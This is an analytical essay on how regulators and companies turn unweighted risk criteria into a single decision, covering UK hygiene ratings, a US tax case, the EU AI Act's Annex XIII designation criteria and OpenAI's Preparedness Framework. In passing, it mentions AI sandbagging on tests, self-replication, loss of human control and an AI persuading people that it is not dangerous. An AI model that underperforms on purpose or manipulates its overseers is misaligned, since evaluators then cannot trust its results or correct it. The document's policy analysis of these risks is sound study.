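# Combining Many Qualitative Risk Criteria into One Regulatory Yes or No

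## What it means to decide by a list of criteria

Regulators often have to turn several unlike considerations into one yes or no. Legislators commonly list these considerations, or criteria, and leave the rest to whoever decides. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to place a general-purpose AI model (one with many possible uses, such as a large language model) in a more heavily regulated class for models with "systemic risk". An official decision that moves a product or firm into such a class is a *designation*. Before making one, the Commission must consider seven criteria, including the number of users and the "quality or size of the training data set" (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*). The Act does not specify how to weigh users against data, or how many criteria must favour designation for the answer to be yes. AI companies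 face much the same task when they decide, under their own safety policies, whether a new model needs extra safeguards.

An official with seven considerations, no weights and a duty to answer has more to do than the wording suggests:

1. Choose the criteria. Legislators have usually done most of this, though some lists let the official add more.
2. Rate the case on each criterion, in words or numbers.
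3. Combine the ratings.
4. Apply a cut-off, the point at which the verdict changes from no to yes.
5. Settle disagreement, if a group decides.
6. Give reasons.

A bare list of criteria tells regulators what to consider, and the law may also require them to reach a yes or no. How they get from the criteria to the decision is left to one person's judgment or to discussion in a meeting.

### A restaurant inspection

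Food hygiene inspections in the United Kingdom make a good example because the councils that run them publish the in-between steps. An officer visits a café and looks at how hygienically the staff handle food, what condition the building is in, and how well the business manages and documents food safety. Cheltenham Borough Council's *How your food hygiene rating is calculated* gives the points. Food handling and the building can each score from 0 to 25 and management from 0 to 30, with low scores good. The total then fixes a grade from 5, which Blackpool Council's *Food hygiene rating scheme* describes as "very good", down to 0:

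| Total points | Highest score allowed on any one criterion | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 25–30 | 10 | 3 |
| 35–40 | 15 | 2 |
| 45–50 | 20 | 1 |
| Over 50 | No limit | 0 |

Each of the three things the officer looks at is a *criterion*, and the score on it is a *rating*. A *weight* is how much one criterion counts compared with the others. Here the points set the weights, since very bad management can count for 30 points against a café and a very bad building for only 25. The table is a *combination rule*, which turns several ratings into one verdict. A *scoring rubric* is a fixed set of questions with fixed points and a cut-off on the total.

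The table mixes three kinds of combination rule. Adding up the points is *compensatory*, because a good rating on one criterion can make up for a poor one on another. A café with scores of 10, 10 and 0 gets the same grade 4 as one with 10, 5 and 5. The top grade also has a *conjunctive* rule, under which the answer is yes only if the case meets every criterion. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 earn a grade 5, while 0, 5 and 10 add up to the same 15 points but earn only a 4, because the 10 is over the limit for a 5. The limits can lower a grade by several steps. A café with a spotless kitchen, a sound building and a 20 for management gets a 1, although its total alone would put it in grade 4. At the bottom of the scale the rule is *disjunctive*, meaning that any one criterion is enough. A single score of 25 or more brings a grade 0, whatever the other scores are.

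Suppose the council dropped the points and told its officers only to take food handling, the building and management into account, and then to decide whether the café deserves the top grade. These criteria would be an *unweighted list*. The officer would form an overall view of all three without a stated rule for combining them, which is a *holistic judgment*. Two officers might well disagree about the same kitchen, and one officer might judge it differently on different days. This unwanted variation is called *noise*. Points do not remove it, because someone still has to decide whether a greasy extractor fan is worth a 5 or a 10. The Food Standards Agency's *Guidance on implementation and operation of the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* exists to keep local authorities consistent with one another.

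A panel has to take the fifth step, which a single officer can skip. For example, designation might require two criteria, with three officials voting. One official finds that the model meets both criteria, another finds that it meets only the first, and the third finds that it meets only the second. Each criterion then has a two-to-one majority, but only one official thinks the model should be designated. The model is designated if the panel votes on each criterion but not if it votes on the verdict, and an unweighted list gives no guidance on which to do.

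### Seven factors and a salary

An American tax case shows what can go wrong when the intermediate steps of a decision are hidden. A company may deduct a reasonable salary from its taxable income but not a dividend, so owners who run their own company have a motive to label dividends as salary. Exacto Spring, a maker of precision springs, paid its co-founder and chief executive, William Heitz, $1.3 million in 1993 and $1.0 million in 1994. The Internal Revenue Service would accept no more than $381,000 and $400,000. The Tax Court considered seven factors, none with a stated weight, and settled on $900,000 and $700,000.

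On appeal, Posner (1999), then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected this reasoning in *Exacto Spring Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. The figures lay roughly halfway between the two sides' positions, and he thought one would have to be "awfully naive" to believe that seven factors had produced them. The government's lawyer conceded that the Tax Court might have pulled them out of a hat. The Tax Court had rated every factor as neutral or in the company's favour, yet the company still lost. In its one sentence of explanation, the court weighed Heitz's talents against the reasonable return shareholders had earned, although that return also favoured the company.

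The dispute was over an amount, where a designation is a yes or no, but the steps are the same and Posner found fault with most of them. The ratings overlapped: the extent of Heitz's services, the difficulty of replacing him and his contribution to the business were close to being one consideration, so that the first four factors were "really only two". Anyone who counted factors would have counted the same merit more than once. The list also had a gap. An owner with splendid qualifications who did no work at all could pass most of it, and a judge who refused the deduction would have to do so for reasons found outside the list. (The first factor does mention services rendered, so the better version of this point may be that nothing gave that factor a veto.)

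The length of a list is also not very informative. Posner cited a version with 21 factors. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, compared several of these pay tests and observed that the longer ones mostly list separately what the shorter ones group together.

### Three legal forms

Lawmakers who want a yes or no can write a bright-line test, which depends on a single fact. They can also require a case to meet every item on a list, as for the top hygiene grade, or write a list for the decider to "take into account".

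The AI Act uses both a numerical threshold and a list of criteria to take into account. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission can still place a model below that threshold in the same class if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, "having regard to" the criteria in an annex. The annex, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to "take into account" each criterion. Recital 111 describes this as an "overall assessment of the criteria", which amounts to a holistic judgment.

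In *Weyerhaeuser Company v. Costle* (1978), the D.C. Circuit considered how much the phrase "take into account" requires of an agency. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on industrial water pollution. In doing so, the EPA had to consider the cost of the technology "in relation to" the reduction in pollution, and to "take into account" the age of equipment, engineering, other environmental effects and whatever else it thought appropriate. The judges held that the first phrase required a limited balancing of costs against benefits, while the second left the EPA free to decide how to structure its analysis and weigh the factors. For the factors under the second phrase, a court would check only that the agency had informed itself and had expressly reached its own conclusion about how those factors bore on the limits. The judges reasoned in part that the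 agency could add factors of its own, which would have upset any fixed set of weights.

Paper manufacturers complained that the EPA had given too little weight to the air pollution and sludge from treating waste water. The agency had estimated the sludge and the extra energy (2.4% of the industry's total use, and an 18% increase for the dirtiest group of mills), and had stated its conclusions. The judges held that this was enough and declined to decide whether the agency had weighed these effects correctly. This is an American reading of an American statute, and European judges may ask more of the Commission, but it shows that the phrase can require very little of a regulator.

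### Why legislators leave the weights out

The pollution statute was a compromise between the House of Representatives and the Senate. The House worried more about the economic effects of strict limits. The statute required regulators to balance costs against benefits for the standards that applied from 1977, but only to consider costs for those due in 1983. Both chambers could vote for the same text because it did not specify how much weight each factor should get.

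Listing criteria without saying how to combine them seems to be common. Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 congressional staff members who draft legislation and asked why statutes end up ambiguous. Of these, 99% cited the need for consensus, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% lack of time and 91% a wish to leave the decision to an agency. 77% said that drafters did not know the best answer. The survey was about ambiguity in general, not lists of criteria, but each of those reasons would also lead a drafter to name seven considerations without saying how to combine them.

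Uncertainty about the best answer matters a good deal for AI. Recital 111 says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities only after its release, and that the computing threshold will need adjustment as hardware and algorithms improve. A list can also widen an agency's powers. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that if Congress had not mentioned other environmental effects, the EPA might have had no authority to soften a water rule that was damaging the land or air.

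A developer who knows that the line is at 10^25 operations can evade it by stopping just short, whereas an overall assessment has no exact line to stay under. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen made a related argument about criminal defences such as duress, that vague terms let judges be fair while making the defence harder for wrongdoers to exploit (summarised in Shiffrin 2010, *Inducing Moral Deliberation*). But flexible criteria also give regulated companies more room to argue. Congress let plants that discharge hot water argue that the river or sea could absorb the heat, and by 1977 a Senate report was calling that limited exemption a "gaping loophole". I would therefore not assume that a vague test is harder to evade.

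 Vagueness moves the contest from the measurement to the argument, where the side with more lawyers and data may do better.

### The price in predictability

Legal scholars call this trade-off rules versus standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when a law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule, such as a speed limit, its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard, such as "drive safely", its content afterwards. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question. The hygiene table is a complicated rule, while "drive safely" is a very simple standard. An unweighted list falls in between, since legislators fix the criteria in advance and the decider weighs them case by case.

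Kaplow argues that the choice between rules and standards depends largely on how much work each requires. Precise rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for officials and for people trying to find out in advance where they stand. If a rule takes F more hours to write than a standard and saves c hours each time somebody applies it, the rule takes less work overall once there are more than F/c applications. A hypothetical rule that took 1,000 extra hours to draft and saved 20 hours per case would break even after 50 cases. Rules therefore suit frequent and similar cases, and standards suit rare and varied ones. Designations of AI models ought to be rare, which favours a list. But each time a developer has to work out whether designation is likely also counts as an application, which favours precise rules.

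Posner objected to the salary test partly because companies had to set executive pay without knowing what the Tax Court would later accept. In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, Antonin Scalia (1989), then a US Supreme Court justice, thought predictability important enough that even a bad rule is sometimes better than none. He cared at least as much about equal treatment. Children will accept a ban on television, but not if a sibling is allowed to watch, and a losing party is no happier to hear that "that earlier case had nine factors, this one has nine plus one". Rules also bind the judge who announces them, whereas a judge who decides one case "on balance" can strike the opposite balance in the next, and critics will struggle to prove the two decisions inconsistent.

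Scalia granted that every rule fits some cases badly, and he left room for discretion where nobody can write a rule for all contingencies. Lawson and Calabresi (2014) reply in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law* that the US Constitution relies on standards far more than Scalia's position would suggest.

Shiffrin defends standards more ambitiously, treating their vagueness as a benefit. People can follow a clear rule by rote, but to act "reasonably" or "in good faith" they have to think about what they owe to others. Shiffrin gives the example of several European villages where planners removed signs, road markings and speed humps. Speeds fell and accidents became less severe, apparently because drivers began to pay attention. Shiffrin does not claim that standards are always better, and adds that a sudden switch could work badly for people who have come to depend on rules. Brian Sheppard objects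 that a rule that conflicts with another norm can provoke more moral thought than a standard. It is unclear whether a vague list leads regulated companies to think about risk or only to seek legal advice. The traffic evidence cannot settle this, because a driver who guesses wrong may be hurt, whereas a company may mostly hurt others.

Replacing a list with one clear test has its own difficulties. Posner asked whether an independent investor would be content with the company's returns. Exacto's investors could have expected 13% a year and got more than 20%, so Heitz's salary was presumptively reasonable and the company won. Posner saw at once that the test needed exceptions, such as for a firm that finds oil under its factory and then multiplies the owner's pay. Listokin found other "peculiar outcomes." The test in effect turns the shareholders' stake into a fixed claim, like a loan, so profits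 above an adequate return can leave the company as deductible salary. Judges elsewhere were also slow to give up their factors, as the title of *Courts Don't Follow* (2013) indicates.

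## The EU's criteria for designating AI models with systemic risk

The AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk in either of two ways. The model can have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above a compute threshold, or the Commission can designate it based on the seven unweighted criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission needs these criteria mainly for models below the threshold. Once a model is classified, its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack.

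### The compute presumption and the rebuttal

Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do. This standard rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the European Commission changes it. A model from 2024 could remain above the threshold long after newer models have surpassed its capabilities. The threshold counts compute used for the main training run, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. In an early set of answers about the Act, the Commission estimated that training a model that reaches the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, which only a handful of companies were then spending.

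Compute is only a proxy for capability. The first route also allows benchmarks and other technical evaluations, so a model below the compute threshold can qualify without a Commission decision if it is among the most capable.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Notification can come this early because developers allocate computing power well before training, so they can know in advance that a model will reach the threshold, according to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

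The provider may send arguments with its notification that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the class. The presumption thus puts the burden of proof on the provider. The arguments must address risk rather than capability, so a developer whose huge training run produced a mediocre model would still have to argue that it poses no systemic risk. That argument is plausible for cyberattacks, but much less so for a chatbot with fifty million users.

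### The seven criteria

For a model below the compute threshold, the Commission has to justify the designation itself. The table paraphrases the 2024 wording of the list of criteria, taken from *Annex XIII*, a copy published by the compliance company Prighter. The Annex does not sort its criteria into types, so the types in the last column are an interpretation.

| Point | Criterion | What it measures |
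|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model | Input |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set | Input |
| (c) | Training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time or energy | Input |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Mostly capability |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability |
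| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The first three criteria, which cover parameter count, training data and training compute, overlap heavily. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) uses a standard approximation in which training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 60% of the 10^25 threshold. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can estimate the third, so rating them separately mostly counts the same fact three times. Data quality is the exception, because a developer with unusually good data may get a capable model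 from a training run that falls below the compute threshold.

The repetition would also tend to bias a tally of the criteria against designation. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is already in the class unless its provider rebuts the presumption, so the models that need an Annex XIII decision will nearly always have used less compute. An official who tallied the seven points would tend to find two or three against designation before considering what the model can do. Meanwhile, point (e) counts only once, though it covers at least five considerations, including autonomy and access to tools, which plausibly matter more to the danger than the parameter count does. Posner's complaint that four of the salary factors were really two applies here as well.

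The two reach criteria overlap less than they seem to, because point (f) covers businesses and point (g) covers end-users, and one business customer may build an app with millions of users. Point (g) sets no numerical threshold. Point (f) is the only criterion with its own presumption, which is broad: it applies once the provider has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users, whether or not they use it much. The Commission may then presume that the model has a high impact on the market through its reach, but this establishes only one of the seven criteria.

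### What an "overall assessment" leaves open

The Act sets no weights, order or minimum number for these criteria, which leaves the Commission discretion over how to combine them. US law does much the same with its list for financial companies. The choice of rule can change the outcome for a hypothetical model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations that scores somewhat below the best models on benchmarks and has 12,000 registered business users and 20 million end-users in the EU. Under a conjunctive rule, which requires a model to meet every criterion, the Commission would not designate it because its inputs are too small. Under a disjunctive rule, which requires only one, the Commission would designate it for its reach alone. Under a compensatory rule, which lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another, the answer would depend on how much weight its 20 million end-users carry relative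 to its benchmark scores, which the Act does not specify.

The AI Act is unclear about whether a model's reach alone can justify designation. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact "due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, which would make reach sufficient by itself. But Article 3(65) ties the definition of systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities". Article 51 does not resolve the conflict. Its second route covers models with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in the first route, but the first route mentions only capabilities, so nothing states what an "equivalent impact" would be equivalent to. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but are not binding in the way articles are, which weakens the case that reach alone is enough.

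A provider could also argue that meeting the criteria is not enough, and that the Commission must separately show that the model poses systemic risk. Article 52 gives this some support, since the Commission designates a model "as presenting systemic risks". The definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market, either through reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. None of the seven criteria in Annex XIII measures harm, so a decision that considered only those criteria might never address that part of the definition.

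The Commission could reasonably reply that under Article 51 a model "shall be classified" as a model with systemic risk if it meets either condition, and that the second condition requires only equivalent capabilities or impact. Under Article 52, the Commission also designates and later reassesses models on the basis of the Annex XIII criteria, which suggests that legislators meant those criteria to be the test for systemic risk, not a preliminary to it. This seems the better reading, but a careful official would probably still add a finding about harm, since it would take little effort and help the designation survive an appeal.

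### Alerts, reassessment and amendment

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms and must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers. A simple majority of members can approve an alert, and one third can authorise a request for the Commission to demand documents from a provider.

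An alert must give facts and reasons, but the panel decides by majority vote on the alert as a whole. As with the three officials in the previous section, a majority could therefore support the verdict without a majority agreeing on any particular ground for it.

The Act is also slightly inconsistent about which alerts can lead to designation. The text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu allows an alert on the ground that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52 mentions only the first ground when it describes alerts that lead to designation. A provider might cite this to support the argument that designation requires an actual risk. The difference may not matter in practice, because the Commission can always act on the panel's point on its own initiative.

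A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A collapse in user numbers would presumably qualify, and the arrival of much stronger models might too, because the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models. The Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess.

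The Commission can also amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating the criteria". It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. "Specifying" arguably covers setting numerical cut-offs for each criterion, and perhaps weights. The Commission may also need to amend the annex before it can rely on anything beyond the seven listed criteria, because Annex XIII has no catch-all like the one in the EPA's pollution statute, which let the agency consider whatever else it thought appropriate.

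### How outside experts would measure the criteria

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. The studies are the most detailed public attempt to turn the criteria into measurements, but they do not represent the Commission's position.

#### Reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an AI-written article does not count, because otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model. The paper proposes counting registered users who send more than some number of requests in a month, or IP addresses where a service has no registration. For models that other software calls automatically, it proposes counting account holders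 and having the operators of that software report their users too.

Röttger and colleagues reject public proxies such as downloads and press coverage, which are poor measures of use and easy to inflate. They also reject surveys, since most people do not know which version of a model they are talking to. Instead, they propose using companies' own figures, with monthly reports from every company serving more than a few thousand users. They expect this to cover hundreds of companies. The regulator would add up the totals for each model and treat reach as a relevant factor only above a much higher threshold, probably in the millions of users. The researchers leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

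Röttger and colleagues care about reach because of bias. A slight political slant is trivial in one conversation, but across millions it could shift public opinion, even if the model is far from the technical frontier. They judge such harms less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certain to be happening already. This is a reasonable case for including reach, but adding it to capability is awkward because the two criteria concern different harms with different remedies. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a reach trigger could dilute the Act's focus on the most capable models. It would also require roughly monthly reassessment as user numbers change, whereas the procedure makes a provider wait six months before requesting a reassessment.

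#### Capability

Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose assessing the first route, high-impact capabilities, with a weighted score from a set of general benchmarks. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. The regulator would choose a reference model to set the cut-off, and experts would review the approach every six months.

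This would supply explicit weights, which the Act lacks. But the weights would depend on how benchmark scores vary together, not on how much each skill contributes to danger. If scores on a test of biological knowledge were only weakly correlated with the other scores, the method could give that test little weight, even if regulators were very worried about biological weapons.

Burden and colleagues address the earlier question of whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, and test several combination rules on real models. For each of four areas, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, they find the difficulty level at which a model succeeds half the time. They then average the levels in three ways. A strong area offsets a weak one most under the arithmetic mean, less under the geometric mean, and least under the harmonic mean.

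Which of Burden and colleagues' 15 models passed depended almost entirely on the cut-off and hardly at all on the choice of average. Eight models pass on all three averages with a cut-off of 3.5, four with 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 with 4.5. The cut-off also produced some odd results. Burden and colleagues cite GPT-4o as the sort of model that a cut-off of 4.0 captures, but it averages only 3.90 in their results, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family gets 4.13. They also tried pass marks for each area, and found that requiring one more or one fewer pass could change the status of several models.

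The averaging rule may matter more for designation than it did for these models, which had fairly even scores across the four areas. Annex XIII's criteria cover unlike things, and a model may rate 9 on reach and 1 on compute. Those ratings have an arithmetic mean of 5, a geometric mean of 3 and a harmonic mean of 1.8.

#### Harmful tendencies

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes adding tests of harmful behaviour, because capability alone does not determine whether a model is dangerous. Every general-purpose model would first undergo an inexpensive screen for capability and for warning signs of manipulation or loss of human control. Models above a capability threshold, or meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more expensive tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

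Vanschoren calls this a "dual trigger" but doesn't make clear whether a model must meet both conditions or just one. If a model had to be highly capable and also fail the safety tests, the rule would exempt capable models that behave well in testing. If either condition were enough, the rule would catch the weaker but dangerous models that motivate the proposal. The arguments favour the second version, though the first tier would still exempt most weak models before anyone ran the detailed tests.

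Vanschoren describes the tests for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage, and warns that developers could game fixed benchmarks or make their models underperform on purpose. None of these four proposals contains a rule for combining capability, harmful tendencies and reach into the overall assessment described in Recital 111.

### The law in 2026 and the missing designations

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes delay the rules for high-risk AI systems and respond to problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's version of 27 July 2026 marks amended passages and shows none in Articles 51 and 52.

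The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can order a model's withdrawal or fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to its publication *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's AI Office, which is in charge of enforcement, prefers to start with technical discussions with providers, and had been holding them for a year by August 2026.

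As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission designating any model under Annex XIII. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the new powers, names no designated model. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should appear there. The most likely explanation is that the compute presumption already covers the models regulators worry about most, which leaves Annex XIII for unusual cases. Without any designations, nobody outside the Commission knows how it would weigh the criteria.

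The AI Office's priorities may partly determine which models it designates, before it formally weighs the criteria. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reports that the office has limited resources and that people already disagree about where to spend them. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, urged the Commission not to focus only on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. If the office agrees, it will look harder at widely used models, and if not, at benchmarks and autonomy, though it could cite the same seven criteria in either case.

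### Two other ways of judging risk under the Act

Article 7(2) contains a second unweighted set of factors, which the Commission takes into account when deciding whether to add new uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems. The list covers areas such as hiring and education. The 2024 wording of Article 7(2) has eleven factors, including the harm a system has already caused, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, whether its results are reversible, and its likely benefits.

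These factors come much closer to describing risk than parameter counts do. The Commission has no set weights for the eleven factors, but it knows it must use them to decide whether a new use poses a risk at least as great as the uses already on the list. The new use must also fall within one of the listed areas. Annex XIII includes a comparison with the most advanced models, but it compares power or popularity more than harm.

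Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, much of the judgment passes to its provider. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that most leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed, providers must set and justify their own criteria for whether a systemic risk is acceptable. They define measurable tiers of risk, usually based on what the model can do, and may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Regulators can question those criteria, but the code sets no common cut-off, so two companies with equally capable models could accept different levels of risk and both follow the code.

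## How AI companies decide that a risk threshold has been reached

The EU's code lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so companies make many of the decisions themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its rules and a series of decisions made under them, so outsiders can compare the two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first issued in December 2023. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

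OpenAI's policy uses *capability thresholds*, which describe levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. A model at the High threshold could significantly worsen an existing danger, such as terrorism with known pathogens, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it.

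OpenAI combines its considerations in a different way at each stage of the process:

| Stage | Question | How OpenAI reaches an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | Is this a kind of risk to track? | Five criteria, all of which the risk must meet |
| Defining thresholds | What ability would be dangerous enough? | A description, often two alternatives joined by "or" |
| Rating a model | Has this model reached the threshold? | Holistic judgment on all the evidence |
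| Checking safeguards | Do they reduce the risk enough? | Considerations without weights |
| Deciding | Should the company release the model? | Leadership decides, with advice from a committee |

### Choosing which risks to track

OpenAI tracks an area of AI ability if the risk it creates is all of the following:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
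- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario in that area would meet the definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

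This is a conjunctive rule, so a risk that fails one criterion is excluded no matter how serious it looks on the others. The next section works out the error rates of such rules. Two of the criteria overlap, since a plausible path to severe harm is hard to distinguish from a plausible scenario of severe harm. Posner's objection to overlapping factors matters less here than it did for the Tax Court, because requiring the same fact twice hardly changes which risks pass, whereas counting it twice distorts a tally.

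Unlike the other criteria, measurability describes the state of testing rather than the danger itself, and a risk is no safer because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI has a practical reason to include measurability, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. The company also keeps a list of Research Categories for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. It develops threat models and tests for these abilities, but does not apply the High and Critical thresholds used for tracked risks. The list includes long-range autonomy, the ability to replicate without help, and *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

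Three categories passed in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself.

### Persuasion and nuclear weapons

Persuasion was a tracked risk in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model counted as Critical if it could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in version 2, explaining that many persuasion risks need solutions at the level of society and "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the changes, says the company will instead address these risks through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

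OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion had failed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one candidate, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Mowshowitz granted that this requirement has some merit, because society can deal with some harms after they start. But persuasion may prevent a remedy, because people whom an AI has persuaded will not want to undo the result, and the AI could also persuade them that it isn't dangerously persuasive. This argument is strong for a model at the old Critical level but much weaker for ordinary influence campaigns, which investigators do sometimes expose and stop.

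OpenAI may have had severity in mind instead. Its explanation refers to a "specific definition of severe harms", and persuasion did not become a Research Category, although those categories exist for potentially severe risks that fail one of the other criteria. If severity was the reason, OpenAI was assuming that mass manipulation would not kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That may well be right for the models of 2025, but it is hard to believe of a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

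OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked list to the Research Categories. Its reasons were that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. The last reason means that the risk fails on measurability. Under a compensatory rule, the undoubted severity of a nuclear weapon could have made up for the lack of good tests. Mowshowitz accepted this change as sensible prioritisation but objected to the similar demotion of autonomy and self-replication. The broader complaint was that OpenAI would now defend only against threats it could describe in detail, whereas the first version had treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate category.

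Other companies and lawmakers have not followed OpenAI on persuasion. Google DeepMind, which was also looking for severe risks from frontier models, reached the opposite conclusion five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that the company was adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. It applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the expected result.

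OpenAI then had to list harmful manipulation as a risk again, in a second document that it published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. This document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and its definition of risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, so that category has no threshold for a model to reach. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor use after release.

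### Thresholds with an "or" in them

Once OpenAI tracks a risk, the logic changes. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention"
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal

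The "or" means that meeting any one alternative is enough, which ought to make a yes easier. But the description of flaw-finding contains several conditions that must all be met. On a literal reading, a model that can break into only a few hardened systems would not meet it because they are not "many", and neither would a model that needs an occasional hint, because a human intervened.

A model can also reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in two ways. It must either amount to a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace. Mowshowitz pointed out that at that speed about three generations would pass before anyone could confirm that the model had met the test. OpenAI calls this second test the lagging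 indicator, so it would be a very late backstop in case nobody recognises the superhuman scientist.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement has a single criterion. A model reaches it if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The baseline year matters a good deal. Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI would have been close to the threshold by April 2025 if the baseline had been 2021.

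### Who rates the model

OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold or ask for a deeper investigation by experts or outside testers.

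The scores do not bind the committee. Its finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how reliable the tests are. Some room for judgment is reasonable, because AI tests go out of date within months and a rule that fixed their weights in 2025 would have been useless by 2026. However, two committees could read the same report and reach different findings without either breaking a rule.

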